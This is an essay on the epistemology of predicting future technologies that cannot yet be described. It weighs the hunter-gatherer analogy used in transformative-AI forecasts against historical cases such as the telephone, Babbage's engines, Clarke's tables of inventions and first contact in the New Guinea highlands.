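# Reasoning about future technologies that cannot yet be described

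## The question and the comparison with hunter-gatherers

One question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and its limits, is what people can know now about inventions that nobody can yet describe. Most forecasts begin with a description. An engineer who predicts cheaper batteries or a crewed landing on Mars can say what the thing is, and the remaining question is when it will arrive. Some future technologies may be impossible to describe now because they depend on undiscovered natural laws or do things that nobody has thought of wanting.

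Writers often introduce the problem with an example from the distant past. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) asks readers to imagine living among hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago. Someone tells the group that humans will one day build cities of millions, fly through the air and carry all human knowledge in their pockets. Qureshi writes that the listeners "couldn't even begin to picture" what the speaker meant. The hunter-gatherer comparison is the argument that future technology is as hard for us to picture as ours would have been for them.

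### What the comparison supports

Qureshi concludes that artificial intelligence could replace human labour in the most valuable parts of the economy, and that this could change society radically and very fast. Qureshi also argues that the change would bring dangers, including human extinction, and that too few people are working on them. The comparison with hunter-gatherers makes such a radical change easier to believe. Human life has changed beyond recognition since the first hunter-gatherer bands took up farming, so another change of that size is at least not absurd. Qureshi makes the same point over shorter periods by asking how the world looked before electricity or the printing press.

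In the article's second scenario, hunter-gatherers suddenly find themselves in crowded settlements with epidemics and organised armies, and pre-industrial people have to cope with factory pollution and nuclear missiles. The real changes took centuries or millennia, but Qureshi thinks AI could bring a comparable one within decades or less. Ajeya Cotra, a senior advisor at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours in an interview that there is a "pretty good chance" that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. That would be 10,000 years of progress in about 25. Cotra contrasted this with the more common expectation that the years to 2050 will bring roughly as much change as the years from 2000 to 2025 did.

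All of this is about how large and how fast a change might be. It does not require the new technology to be indescribable, and Qureshi describes much of it: AI workers that companies can copy at will, a flood of scientific discoveries, and new weapons. A reader could accept all of it and still think the technology of 2050 is easy enough to describe, so the claim that we cannot describe it is a separate one.

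The usual vocabulary for the size of the change comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) called AI transformative if it brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, an August 2021 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, gave a shorter definition: AI powerful enough to bring humanity into a "qualitatively different future". Karnofsky's past examples are the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and, most recently, the Industrial Revolution. By extension, any technology is transformative if it changes how people live about as much as farming or industry did.

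Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* explains why the Industrial Revolution should be the yardstick. On its measures of human empowerment and well-being, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than the change that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. The comparison leaves out farming, which mostly began before recorded history. Other writers call AI transformative for smaller effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) collects examples, such as AI transforming companies or strengthening the surveillance powers of authoritarian governments, and judges that these effects fall far short of an agricultural or industrial revolution.

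Karnofsky's definition identifies a technology purely by its effect. It doesn't specify how the AI works, and the 2016 version explicitly leaves room for systems that lack consciousness or many human abilities. Somebody could therefore correctly predict a transformative technology with no idea what it would be. But the definition is vague. Karnofsky admitted in 2016 that it leaves "a great deal of room for judgment", and two reasonable people could disagree about whether the computer has already met it. There is also nothing to measure along the way. Karnofsky pointed out in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that a forecaster can project when world population will reach 10 billion because population is a number with a trend, whereas there is no such number for the "weirdness of the world".

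### Four things to know about a technology

Whether someone can describe a technology depends on what the description has to include. A technology's function is what it does for its user, such as cooling a room, regardless of the device. Its mechanism is how it produces that function, including the natural laws it relies on. Its uses are the purposes for which people take it up, and its social consequences are the changes in how people live once many of them have it. Someone can know one of these without knowing the others. The telephone is a good example because people learned these things about it at very different times.

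People imagined the function long before the mechanism. In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a 1627 story about an island with a great research institute, the islanders "convey sounds in trunks [tubes] and pipes, in strange lines and distances". Bacon had the idea of carrying sound far away and round corners, but the only mechanism he described was tubes and pipes.

Alexander Graham Bell's instrument of 1876 worked on a different principle. According to the Museum of American Heritage's *Talking Wires* (1996), it consisted of a bar magnet, a coil of fine wire and a thin metal disk, and the same device served as both microphone and earphone. A voice makes the disk vibrate close to the magnet, which disturbs the magnetic field and drives a small, varying current through the coil and down the line. At the other end, the current passes through a second coil and alters the pull of a second magnet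 on a second disk, which vibrates in step with the first and reproduces the voice. Bacon could not have described this because it relies on electromagnetic induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field, which Michael Faraday discovered in 1831.

The same thing happened again soon afterward, in 1878, when the journalist Kate Field predicted that two people talking from hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other. Elon University includes her remark in its history of telephone predictions. Field described the function of the video call half a century before television existed.

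Bell's successors knew the telephone's function and mechanism but misjudged its uses. Fischer (1990), in *"Gardez le contact!" L'industrie du téléphone découvre la sociabilité*, a study of American telephone advertising, found that promoters expected people to use the telephone as they used the telegraph, because it descended from the telegraph. Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* reports that companies sold the telephone as a business tool, doctors and drugstores bought it to handle orders, and businessmen told their wives to keep off the line. But when one telephone manager surveyed calls in 1909, 30 percent were "idle gossip", averaging seven and a half minutes each.

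The companies eventually accepted social use of the telephone, though accounts differ on when. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, dates the change to the 1920s, but Smithsonian magazine quotes a California firm that was already selling the telephone in 1911 as a cure for the loneliness of farmers' wives. Even the earlier date is 35 years after Bell's patent.

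The better-known story of Western Union refusing to buy Bell's telephone patents is weaker evidence. Late in 1876 William Orton, the telegraph company's president, turned down the chance to buy all of them for $100,000. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* ranks this as the worst decision in American business history. Orton certainly misjudged what the patents would be worth. But the sound from Bell's first instrument was too faint for commercial service, so Orton could have foreseen the uses of a louder telephone and still refused to buy the patents at a high price.

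Social consequences were the hardest to predict. In 1907 John J. Carty, the chief engineer of AT&T, understood how the telephone worked as well as anyone and had seen three decades of its use. He expected a world telephone system to push all peoples towards a common language and join them in "one brotherhood". More pessimistic observers thought the telephone would put an end to visiting and break up home life. Neither prediction came true. Smithsonian magazine reports that by the middle of the century, studies were finding that telephones had not eroded social contact, and some even found that people with telephones wrote more letters than people without.

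Some early predictions about the telephone were correct. The Elon University history, which draws on Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 book *Forecasting the Telephone*, lists predictions that it would let people move out of cities, help doctors and fire brigades, and change how armies fight. But the list is very long and also includes a prediction that the telephone would bring world peace, so some predictions were likely to come true whatever the forecasters knew. Carty's mistake is consistent with a broader finding in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) that Americans' predictions of the effects of technology came true significantly less often than their predictions of the technology itself.

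Knowledge about a technology can arrive in different orders. With the telephone, function came first and consequences last. The journalist Tom Vanderbilt, speaking to WNYC Studios, described part of this sequence as a common pattern, in which people first try to work out what a new device is for and only then pronounce it a disaster or a salvation. Karnofsky's definition instead starts with the consequences, specifying their scale and leaving the other three kinds of knowledge blank. The telephone is also an easy case because people had wanted to talk across distances for centuries. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke listed it among the inventions that people had expected, as opposed to those that surprised everyone.

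### Being unsure and being unaware

People can lack knowledge of a technology in two ways. One is ordinary uncertainty, like that of a hunter who does not know whether the herd will cross the river above or below the rapids. The hunter has both possibilities in mind, can think one more likely than the other, and can look for tracks to settle the matter.

The same hunter has no opinion about radio, not even that it is unlikely, because the hunter has never thought of it. This condition is called unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure whether it is true. Tracks on the riverbank can change how likely the hunter thinks each of the two crossings is, but they won't make the hunter think of radio. Nor can anyone find out what odds an unaware person would give, because asking the question makes the person aware of the possibility. Ordinary probability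 theory divides probability among a list of possibilities, so it has no obvious place for one that is missing from the list. Decision theorists have built formal models of unawareness to deal with this.

Both conditions can appear in a single sentence. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay on AI and animal welfare, lists what superintelligent AI might bring: Dyson spheres (structures built around a star to capture its energy), molecular nanotechnology, digital minds, self-copying space probes, and "still-weirder things that nobody's conceived of". A reader who is unsure about Dyson spheres can ask a physicist. The last item names no particular technology, so the reader can only be unsure whether anything belongs in that category.

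Karnofsky's forecasts include a similar unspecified item. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives at least a 50 percent chance that, soon after transformative AI arrives, humans as we know them will no longer be the main force in world events, displaced by digital people (conscious people who exist as software), misaligned AI (AI with objectives at odds with human ones) or "something else". Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series* uses digital people as a "concrete, easy-to-visualize example" of where technology could lead. That is a sensible way to choose an example, but it introduces readers to the unfamiliar future through the part that somebody has already pictured. The 50 percent covers all three possibilities, and Karnofsky does not say how much of it belongs to "something else".

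Unawareness can affect some of the four kinds of knowledge but not others. Bacon was aware of the telephone's function but not its mechanism, and weighing the evidence for and against pipes would never have led him to induced currents. The telephone companies' mistake about gossip was an ordinary one. They knew people might chat on the telephone, since they kept complaining about it, but they misjudged how much chatting there would be and what it was worth to them.

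### The comparison as an argument

Written out in steps, the hunter-gatherer comparison goes like this:

1. Hunter-gatherers could not describe our technology.
2. We stand to future technology as they stood to ours.
3. So we cannot describe future technology.

These steps reconstruct the idea that readers tend to take from the comparison, though Qureshi does not draw this conclusion. The analogy works if whatever prevented the hunter-gatherers from describing our technology also prevents us from describing future technology. How much it proves depends on how one interprets three of its terms.

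Describing a technology can mean stating its function, mechanism, uses or social consequences. Qureshi's speaker tells the listeners about functions (flight, a library in the pocket) and one social consequence (cities of millions), but no mechanisms. Being unable to come up with a description is also different from being unable to understand one. Qureshi's listeners cannot picture the future even after hearing about it, but the first premise requires only that they could not have described it themselves.

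An argument about "future technology" needs to specify how far ahead that technology is. Cotra thinks a technological gap as wide as the one between us and hunter-gatherers could open by 2050. Someone who expects the next 25 years to resemble the last 25 may also accept the second premise, but for a date thousands of years away. In that case, the conclusion has no bearing on anything people alive today will see.

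"Cannot" may apply to all future technology or only to some of it. On the strongest reading, hunter-gatherers could not have described any modern technology in any respect, and we are equally unable to describe any future technology. A weaker reading holds only that no hunter-gatherer could have described the mechanisms of some modern technologies, and concludes that we cannot describe the mechanisms of some future ones. Both premises are open to objection on either reading, but a single modern device whose function a hunter-gatherer could have stated would refute the strong version without affecting the weaker one.

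## Kinds of missing knowledge

Hunter-gatherers lacked much of what they would have needed to describe a telephone. They had no wire, no knowledge of electromagnetic induction, and no concept of an electric current. Some of these gaps are much easier to close than others. Anyone can imagine a long, thin thread of something hard and shiny, but a person has to know what a current is before they can understand induction.

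### Clarke's two classes of machine

Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided modern machines into two classes. The first consists of machines that great thinkers of the past would have fully understood. Clarke imagines showing a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine and a helicopter to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The materials and workmanship would astonish them, but they would soon see how the machines worked, and Leonardo would recognise several from his own notebooks. Only the electrical and control systems would confuse them.

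The second class includes the television set, the electronic computer, the nuclear reactor and radar. These would baffle the same four men, who would lack what Clarke calls the "mental framework" for electron beams, transistors and atomic fission.

Complexity does not explain the difference. A steam turbine is an intricate machine, whereas an early atomic bomb is, in principle, two lumps of metal and a way of bringing them together. Clarke imagines telling a scientist of the late nineteenth century about two pieces of a substance called uranium 235 that do nothing when held apart but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of burning coal when suddenly brought together. The scientist would have called this magic, and by about 1890 could have explained why. Energy needs a source, such as a chemical reaction, a battery, a coiled spring, compressed gas or a spinning flywheel, and two lumps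 of metal contain none of these. The claimed output is also more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction can deliver.

Physicists still hold the scientist's principle that energy cannot come from nothing, but the list of sources left out the atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small piece of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the process to keep going. Putting two such pieces together keeps enough neutrons inside for the splitting to multiply. This explanation is short but useless to someone who does not know that atoms have nuclei.

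Knowing about atomic energy was not enough either. According to Clarke, almost all scientists would have laughed at the two lumps of metal until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of the 1930s. Those who thought nuclear energy could ever be released expected to need complicated electrical machinery. In the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke added the DVD, a featureless silver disc, as another simple object that would be very hard to explain.

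Clarke exaggerates when he says that nobody born before the twentieth century could have understood such devices, whatever their education or intelligence. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron in 1897, was born in 1856. Archimedes lacked two thousand years of other people's discoveries. A lack of mental capacity would be another kind of gap, but nothing in Clarke's examples suggests one.

### Expected and unexpected inventions

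Clarke also drew up a table of inventions and discoveries. One column lists those that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody foresaw very far in advance. The other lists ideas that people have had for hundreds or thousands of years. These are the entries in the 1999 edition, rearranged alphabetically, so the rows are not pairs:

| Unexpected | Expected |
|---|---|
| Atomic clocks, Mössbauer effect (gamma rays of extremely exact frequency) | Artificial life |
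| Dating the past (carbon 14 and other methods) | Automobiles |
| Detecting invisible planets | Communication with the dead |
| Determining the composition of celestial bodies | Death rays |
| Electronics | Flying machines |
| Ionosphere, Van Allen belts (zones of charged particles around the Earth) | Immortality |
| Masers, lasers | Invisibility |
| Nuclear energy | Levitation |
| Photography | Observing the past and the future |
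| Quantum mechanics | Spaceships |
| Radio, TV | Steam engines |
| Relativity | Submarines |
| Sound recording | Telepathy |
| Superconductors, superfluids | Telephones |
| Transistors | Teleportation |
| X-rays | Transmutation (turning one element into another) |

Everything in the left column already exists, while the right column includes things Clarke thought might be impossible. The table therefore cannot show what share of inventions come as a surprise.

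Some entries are also doubtful. Television counts as unexpected, but Kate Field had predicted the video call in 1878. Nuclear energy also counts as unexpected, but Clarke himself reports that the physicist Ernest Rutherford made fun of people who predicted it. In both cases somebody had thought of the function, but the mechanism was unexpected.

Most entries in the expected column are functions, such as flying, travelling under water or living for ever, while many in the unexpected column are mechanisms or the theories behind them, such as electronics and quantum mechanics. One achievement can therefore belong in both columns, as transmutation does. Alchemists dreamed of it for centuries, and physicists achieved it with nuclear reactions that no alchemist had imagined.

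In *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, a post on the blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly made a similar list for the decades after Clarke's book. His "perplex the ancient" test was whether an invention would confuse a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Franklin or Leonardo, or whether that inventor would grasp its basic function and workings.

Clarke's stated criterion for his table was whether anyone had foreseen the invention, although Kelly believes it was whether earlier thinkers could have understood it. The two tests can give different results. Nobody foresaw Edison's first phonograph, but Archimedes could have followed every step of how it recorded sound, with a vibrating disk and a needle that pressed a groove into tinfoil. People had expected the telephone for centuries, but it works by induction, which would have baffled him.

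Snarkmarket's *Perplexing DaVinci* (2007), a blog post about Kelly's list, gives organ transplants, the cell phone and the test-tube baby as examples of expected inventions, and DNA fingerprinting, radar and artificial sweeteners as examples of unexpected ones. Kelly argues that genetically modified crops would surprise nobody because genetic modification is another means of breeding, and that the World Wide Web is the universal library people had always wanted. He thinks virtual reality has no good analogy.

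Kelly argues that people expect an invention if it resembles a familiar activity or fantasy they can picture. Almost nothing a pill could do would surprise us, he writes, because everyone can picture swallowing one. Radar and atomic power depend on invisible forces, and he predicts that the most unexpected inventions of the future will too. His own list fits this explanation badly. A powder that tastes like sugar is as easy to picture as a pill, yet he calls artificial sweeteners unexpected. The cell phone depends on invisible radio waves, as radar does, yet he calls it expected. He seems to have judged the cell phone by its function and radar by its mechanism.

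Both lists rest on judgement rather than data. Kelly says that, as far as he knows, Clarke never searched the literature for the earliest mention of each invention, and Kelly admits that his own choices are subjective. A finer classification has to identify exactly what the ancient inventor would be missing.

### Materials and precision

Sometimes people know what a device is for and how it would work but cannot make it. Clarke's example is the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who spent decades in the nineteenth century trying to build calculating machines out of gears. Clarke writes that Babbage failed because nobody could yet make the parts precisely enough.

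Later work contradicts this, at least for one of the machines. Babbage's first design, Difference Engine No. 1, was supposed to calculate tables of mathematical functions and needed 25,000 parts. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*, construction stopped in 1833 because of a dispute over compensating the toolmaker, Joseph Clement, for moving his workshop closer to Babbage's house. About 12,000 unused precision parts ended up as scrap.

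In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to build a later design, Difference Engine No. 2, from Babbage's drawings of the late 1840s. The team used modern manufacturing methods but no more precision than Babbage could have achieved. The Science Museum Group's *Difference Engine No.2, designed by Charles Babbage, 1847-1849, built by Science Museum* records that they completed the main part in June 1991 and added the printing mechanism in 2002. The machine works, and the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that precision did not limit Babbage, and that politics, economics and personalities seem to have mattered as much as technology.

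This does not prove that Babbage could have built everything he designed. Difference Engine No. 2 has 8,000 parts, less than a third as many as the first engine. Clarke was writing about a different machine, the programmable Analytical Engine, which Babbage never finished. Modern tools also saved the museum's team much of the labour of making the parts by nineteenth-century methods.

Even a complete design can leave out things that a maker needs. *The building of a time machine*, the builders' account in Times Higher Education, explains that Babbage's drawings fully defined the engine but did not specify the materials, manufacturing methods, precision or finish. The team had to fill these in from what they knew of nineteenth-century workshops. People who lack this kind of knowledge can usually still say what is missing. Leonardo, for example, could have listed what his flying machines needed,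 starting with a stronger and lighter source of power than human muscle.

### Laws and facts of nature

A person in the 10th century who was asked how people would cool their houses a thousand years later would understand the problem. They might suggest clever solutions, such as building in a cooler place or diverting a stream through the living room. They would not suggest an air conditioner, because it uses the relation between the pressure of a gas and its temperature, a law of nature they would not know.

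An air conditioner pumps a fluid around a closed loop. A compressor squeezes the fluid as a gas until it is hotter than the air outside, so it gives off heat outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow opening into a low-pressure pipe, where it evaporates, becomes colder than the room and absorbs heat from the indoor air. A person in the 10th century who dreamed up the blueprint would still have no reason to think that this loop of pipe would cool anything.

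Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article about advanced AI, uses the same example, set in the 11th century, to define strong uncontainability. An agent (anything that acts to achieve goals) is strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we do not and can use them in solutions that we would not recognise as solutions even if we saw them in advance. In this sense the 21st century is strongly uncontainable for the 11th. By contrast, people of the 11th century could have understood the solution of running cool river water over surfaces in the house, even if they had not thought of it.

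The definition of strong uncontainability is narrow. In Arbital's example, the medieval observers see a sketch of the air conditioner, but nobody runs the machine or explains it. If someone switched it on, the observers would feel the cold air. Strong uncontainability also depends on the domain. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, if it cannot act outside the game.

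An explanation would also help the 10th-century person, because the missing law can be stated without new vocabulary. Air heats up when compressed and cools when it expands, and anyone with a pump can feel it warm up. Clarke's diesel engine depends on the same law, igniting its fuel with air heated by compression. Archimedes would have had to learn this law to fully understand the engine, so even Clarke's first class includes machines that use laws unknown to the ancients.

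### Concepts

The transistor is harder to explain than the air conditioner because the explanation uses concepts that earlier people did not have. A transistor is a tiny piece of material such as silicon, with traces of other elements in some layers. A small voltage or current at one terminal controls a larger current between two others, so the device can amplify a signal or act as a switch without moving parts. Physicists explain this by the behaviour of electrons and "holes", the vacancies that electrons leave behind.

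Franklin knew as much about electricity as anyone in the mid-eighteenth century and thought of it as a fluid. He could have understood the transistor's function by analogy with a sluice gate, which lets a small effort control a large flow of water. But he could not have learned from the analogy, or even from a blueprint, why a trace of phosphorus changes how silicon behaves. Someone can at least follow the pipes in a blueprint of an air conditioner, but a drawing of a transistor shows labeled layers of a solid, and the labels would have meant nothing to Franklin.

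Franklin could have acquired the concepts, as physics students do every year. But no single sentence would have been enough, because each new term depends on others. To understand what a hole is, he would first have needed to learn about electrons and how they are arranged in a solid.

### Questions that nobody can ask

The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger studied what people need in order to know that they do not know something. *On Knowing What One Does Not Know* (Wilholt, 2020) develops Bromberger's answer into a set of conditions. The person must understand the question, believe that it has a correct answer, and believe that they do not know the answer. The question must also have an answer that the person does not know.

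Columbus failed one of these conditions because he thought he knew how far it was from the Canary Islands to Japan, although the true distance was almost five times his estimate. Wilholt calls all ignorance that people do not recognise in themselves "opaque". This category is broader than unawareness because it includes cases like Columbus's, where someone has the question in mind but is wrong about the answer.

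Wilholt calls ignorance "thoroughly opaque" when people's concepts and beliefs prevent them from stating the relevant question or seeing that it has an answer. One example is the question of what force keeps the planets in their orbits. A physicist in the tradition of Aristotle believed that heavenly bodies move in circles by nature, so no force was needed, and arguably lacked the required concept of force as well. Such a physicist could correct a false belief that mayflies have four legs by looking at one, but discovering the question about the planets would have been a tremendous intellectual achievement.

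Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, makes a similar distinction between facts we can ask about but never learn and facts, if there are any, that we cannot even ask about. Whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* was odd or even is an example of the first kind.

DNA fingerprinting, from Kelly's list, shows how such a gap affects technology. A detective in 1850 could ask who had held a knife but not whose DNA was on it. The first question was enough to say what the future technique would do, but the second, which leads to the mechanism, needed a concept that nobody had. Carbon-14 dating likewise answers the old question of how old something is. Some functions, however, don't correspond to any everyday question. For example, nobody could have wanted a map of the Van Allen belts to protect satellites before anyone knew of charged particles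 around the Earth.

People can work towards questions they cannot yet ask. Haas and Vogt argue in *Incomplete Ignorance* that a completely ignorant person could not come up with any question, so anyone who inquires must start with some provisional concepts. Wilholt gives the example of Einstein, who wondered what someone chasing a light beam at the speed of light would observe. Physicists could understand that question before relativity existed, and pursuing it helped Einstein form concepts that made further questions possible.

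### Uses and consequences

The last kind of gap concerns a device's effects, which people may not foresee even when they understand the device. Kelly reports Clarke as saying that the automobile was easy to imagine because everyone could picture a carriage without a horse. The difficult part was imagining what would follow once everyone had a car, including vast parking lots and drive-through services.

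Someone in 1890 could easily have understood a drive-through restaurant, which needs only a kitchen, a window and customers who stay in their vehicles. But to predict it, they would have had to work out how many people would own cars, where those people would then choose to live, and how businesses would respond, all of which depend on the choices of millions of people. A commenter on Snarkmarket's post makes a similar point about the printing press. Printers who already used carved wooden blocks could have foreseen movable type, but not what it would do for literature in everyday languages.

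Precedents can help predict some consequences of a new technology. Clarke notes that Julius Caesar banned wheeled vehicles from Rome in daylight in 46 BC because of congestion, so a historian could have predicted traffic jams. Even so, Clarke largely confined *Profiles of the Future* to technology and left out the society that would be built on it. He thought scientific extrapolation followed some general laws but politics and economics did not.

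### What people would recognise

Arbital's example suggests comparing the five gaps by how much a person would need to be shown before recognising a solution to their problem. The person would first get a description of the solution, then a blueprint without any explanation, and finally a working device.

Recognising a solution takes more than understanding what it is supposed to do. In the foreword to the 1999 edition, Clarke says that in 1962 he would have believed in a book-sized object containing a whole library. If someone had added that he could find any word in it instantly and display it in scores of typefaces, he would have understood the description but protested that no imaginable technology could do that.

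Nobody can run the test on a person from the 10th century, so the answers below are judgements, like Clarke's and Kelly's lists.

| What is missing | From a description | From a blueprint | From a working device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials or precision (Babbage's engine) | Yes | Yes, though it may seem impossible to build | Yes |
| A law or fact of nature (air conditioner) | Understands the purpose but has no reason to believe in the method | No | Yes, on feeling the cold air |
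| A concept (transistor) | Understands the purpose by analogy | No | Yes, if it drives something with a visible effect, such as a radio |
| The question (DNA fingerprinting) | Only as an answer to a rougher question | No | Only after trying it on samples from known people |
| Uses and consequences (car) | Yes, including the parking lots | Recognises the car but not what will follow | Recognises the car but not what will follow |

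The first gap differs from the next three because people who have the blueprint can see that the design makes sense. Babbage's contemporaries could see this about his machine. Clarke quotes a biographer who called it a "monument of theoretical genius" and expected it to remain a theoretical possibility forever. A 10th-century builder with the plans for an air conditioner would have no such confidence in the design.

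A working device shows that something is possible without showing why. In 1839 Alexandre Edmond Becquerel discovered the photovoltaic effect, in which light produces an electric voltage or current. Physicists could observe the effect but not explain it, and Wilholt notes that their interest faded after about two years.

Real devices usually involve more than one gap. To build an atomic bomb, a scientist in 1890 would have needed the concept of a nucleus, the fact that uranium 235 can sustain a chain reaction, and an industry able to separate it from ordinary uranium. The 10th-century householder lacked both the gas law and the concept of electricity, but could in principle have done without electricity by using a waterwheel to drive the compressor.

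The knowledge missing for a given function can also depend on the mechanism. Babbage understood the principles of a computer made of gears and lacked only the means to build it. An electronic computer was beyond him because he had no concept of electronics. Clarke describes him as two technological revolutions ahead of his time, since even a finished mechanical engine would have been thousands or millions of times slower than an electronic one.

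Wilholt uses two terms from Bromberger to help explain why people may not notice what they are missing. A person is in a "p-predicament" when they believe that a question has a right answer but can think of none that survives their own objections. Bromberger's example is prison guards who discover an escape tunnel but cannot imagine how the prisoner got rid of the dirt. A person is in a "b-predicament" when the right answer is beyond anything they can conceive, whether or not they realise it. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier was in a b-predicament when he tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He suspected an undiscovered planet, but the true explanation needed general relativity.

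The 10th-century householder resembles Le Verrier more than the prison guards. The stream through the living room is a reasonable answer, so the householder has no reason to look for an unknown law about gases. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell was more like the guards. In 1877 he admitted that no available hypothesis could explain the measured heat capacities of gases, and he thought that such "thorough conscious ignorance" came before every real advance in knowledge. Physicists solved the problem only in the twentieth century, using quantum mechanics.

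## How far the comparisons with hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees hold

The hunter-gatherer comparison depends on the claims that hunter-gatherers could not have described our technology and that we are in the same position with future technology. Writers on advanced AI often add a comparison with chimpanzees. This comparison is stronger because a chimpanzee could not learn what a telephone is even with excellent teaching, while hunter-gatherers only lacked the chance to learn.

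### What earlier people could have described

In *Why Futurism Has a Cultural Blindspot* (Nautilus, 2015), Tom Vanderbilt doubts that people in the past found later technology as unimaginable as we like to think. He disputes the claim that nobody at the start of the twentieth century could have dreamed of what transport would look like fifty years later. Zeppelins were flying in 1900, and a car had killed a pedestrian in New York the year before. Vanderbilt took the subway to a café, wrote the essay there, and sent it electronically to a distant editor. In the 1920s he could have taken the same subway to a coffee shop and sent his text by telegram, though less efficiently.

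These examples cover about a century, and everyone in them already lived with engines and electricity. Someone who has seen a zeppelin can more easily imagine an airliner. Vanderbilt's cases therefore count against careless versions of the comparison, but we can learn little from them about people who lived 15,000 years ago.

Hunter-gatherers could have described what some modern devices do. Anyone who had struggled with damp wood could have wished for a way to make fire on demand, which is what a cigarette lighter provides. A steel axe does the same work as a stone one, but faster. Either example is enough to refute the strong reading of the comparison. The weaker reading is unaffected because it is only about how devices work.

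Vanderbilt thinks forecasters are worse at predicting culture than devices. A film from the 1960s about the office of the future correctly included something like the fax machine, but showed no women in the office. Pictures from the 1950s showed families playing board games in self-driving cars, while Vanderbilt expects people to use the time for work. These forecasters belonged to the same civilisation as the people who later proved them wrong, so this kind of mistake does not require a huge technological gap.

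### Advantages over the hunter-gatherers

We are better placed to reason about future technology than hunter-gatherers were to reason about ours, partly because we have a physics that experiments have tested over an enormous range of conditions. It lets us work out some properties of a machine without knowing its design, which hunter-gatherers could not have done for a telephone. Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam on the Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and uses its energy. Naam can calculate a limit on how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and he can tell that several of them working together would have to wait for signals travelling between stars at the speed of light.

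Another advantage is writing, which preserves a record of earlier surprises. Arthur C. Clarke could compile a table of unexpected inventions only because people had written down what they expected. Organised research also helps, since it employs people to look for and publish things that nobody can explain, such as the heat capacities that puzzled Maxwell.

People today also expect change. A band whose tools had hardly changed in living memory had little reason to wonder what tools its descendants would use. Someone who has seen the internet arrive knows there will be more inventions and can at least ask what they might be.

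These advantages do not ensure that we can foresee new technologies. A person can know the gas laws and never think of an air conditioner, and a record of past surprises does not include the next one. But the advantages leave us better placed than the comparison suggests, and they bear directly on knowledge of mechanisms, where the weaker reading is strongest.

A common reply is to generalize from the history of physics. In the 1870s the Munich physicist Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck against a career in physics because the subject was almost complete. Planck later started quantum theory. In 1894 the American physicist Albert Michelson thought it probable that physicists had firmly established most of the grand underlying principles, and Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year. If those generations were wrong, it would be strange for ours to be the first to have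 the true laws of the universe.

The induction is weaker than these stories make it seem. People repeat Jolly's and Michelson's remarks because they turned out to be so wrong, but Maxwell, writing between the two, openly acknowledged a gap in physics. The discoveries that followed also left much of physics intact. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics, and the principle that energy cannot come from nothing survived the discovery of the atomic nucleus. History therefore gives more reason to expect additions to physics than its collapse. However, one addition was enough to make the atomic bomb possible, so the induction does support the modest conclusion that some future mechanisms may rely on laws nobody knows yet.

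### First contact in New Guinea and Australia

Real meetings between societies with very different technology are better evidence than imaginary hunter-gatherers, whose reactions a writer can make up. Some of these meetings happened recently enough for participants to describe them on film.

In the 1920s, outsiders believed the mountains in the interior of New Guinea were too steep for anyone to live in. When the Australian gold prospectors Michael, James and Daniel Leahy climbed into them in the early 1930s, they found wide valleys full of gardens, which by later estimates fed a million people. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Reckoning*, the highlanders used stone tools and did not know anyone lived beyond the mountains.

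Michael Leahy took a film camera with him. Half a century later, the filmmakers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson combined his footage with interviews of surviving highlanders and prospectors in the documentary *First Contact* (1983), and published a book of the same name in 1987. Yee (1993), reviewing the book in *First Contact*, stresses how badly the two sides misunderstood each other and adds that the book also draws on Leahy's diaries.

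Many highlanders first took the newcomers for the dead. One man, a boy at the time, told the filmmakers that his people believed the dead went to a distant place, "turned white and came back as spirits". Another witness, Gelepet-amelaho of the Goroka Valley, recalled deciding they were probably "men from the sky". Munster (1986), in *A History of Contact and Change in the Goroka Valley*, notes that the strangers arrived there from the east, where people thought their ancestors lived, so the direction surprised nobody.

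The highlanders explained machines in the same way. When the Leahys played a wind-up gramophone, listeners thought it was "a box full of ghosts", as one of them recounts in a clip described by Australian Screen's *First Contact*. This was a reasonable guess, because they had correctly noticed that the box produced the voices of people who were not there, and ghosts were the only thing they knew of that could do that.

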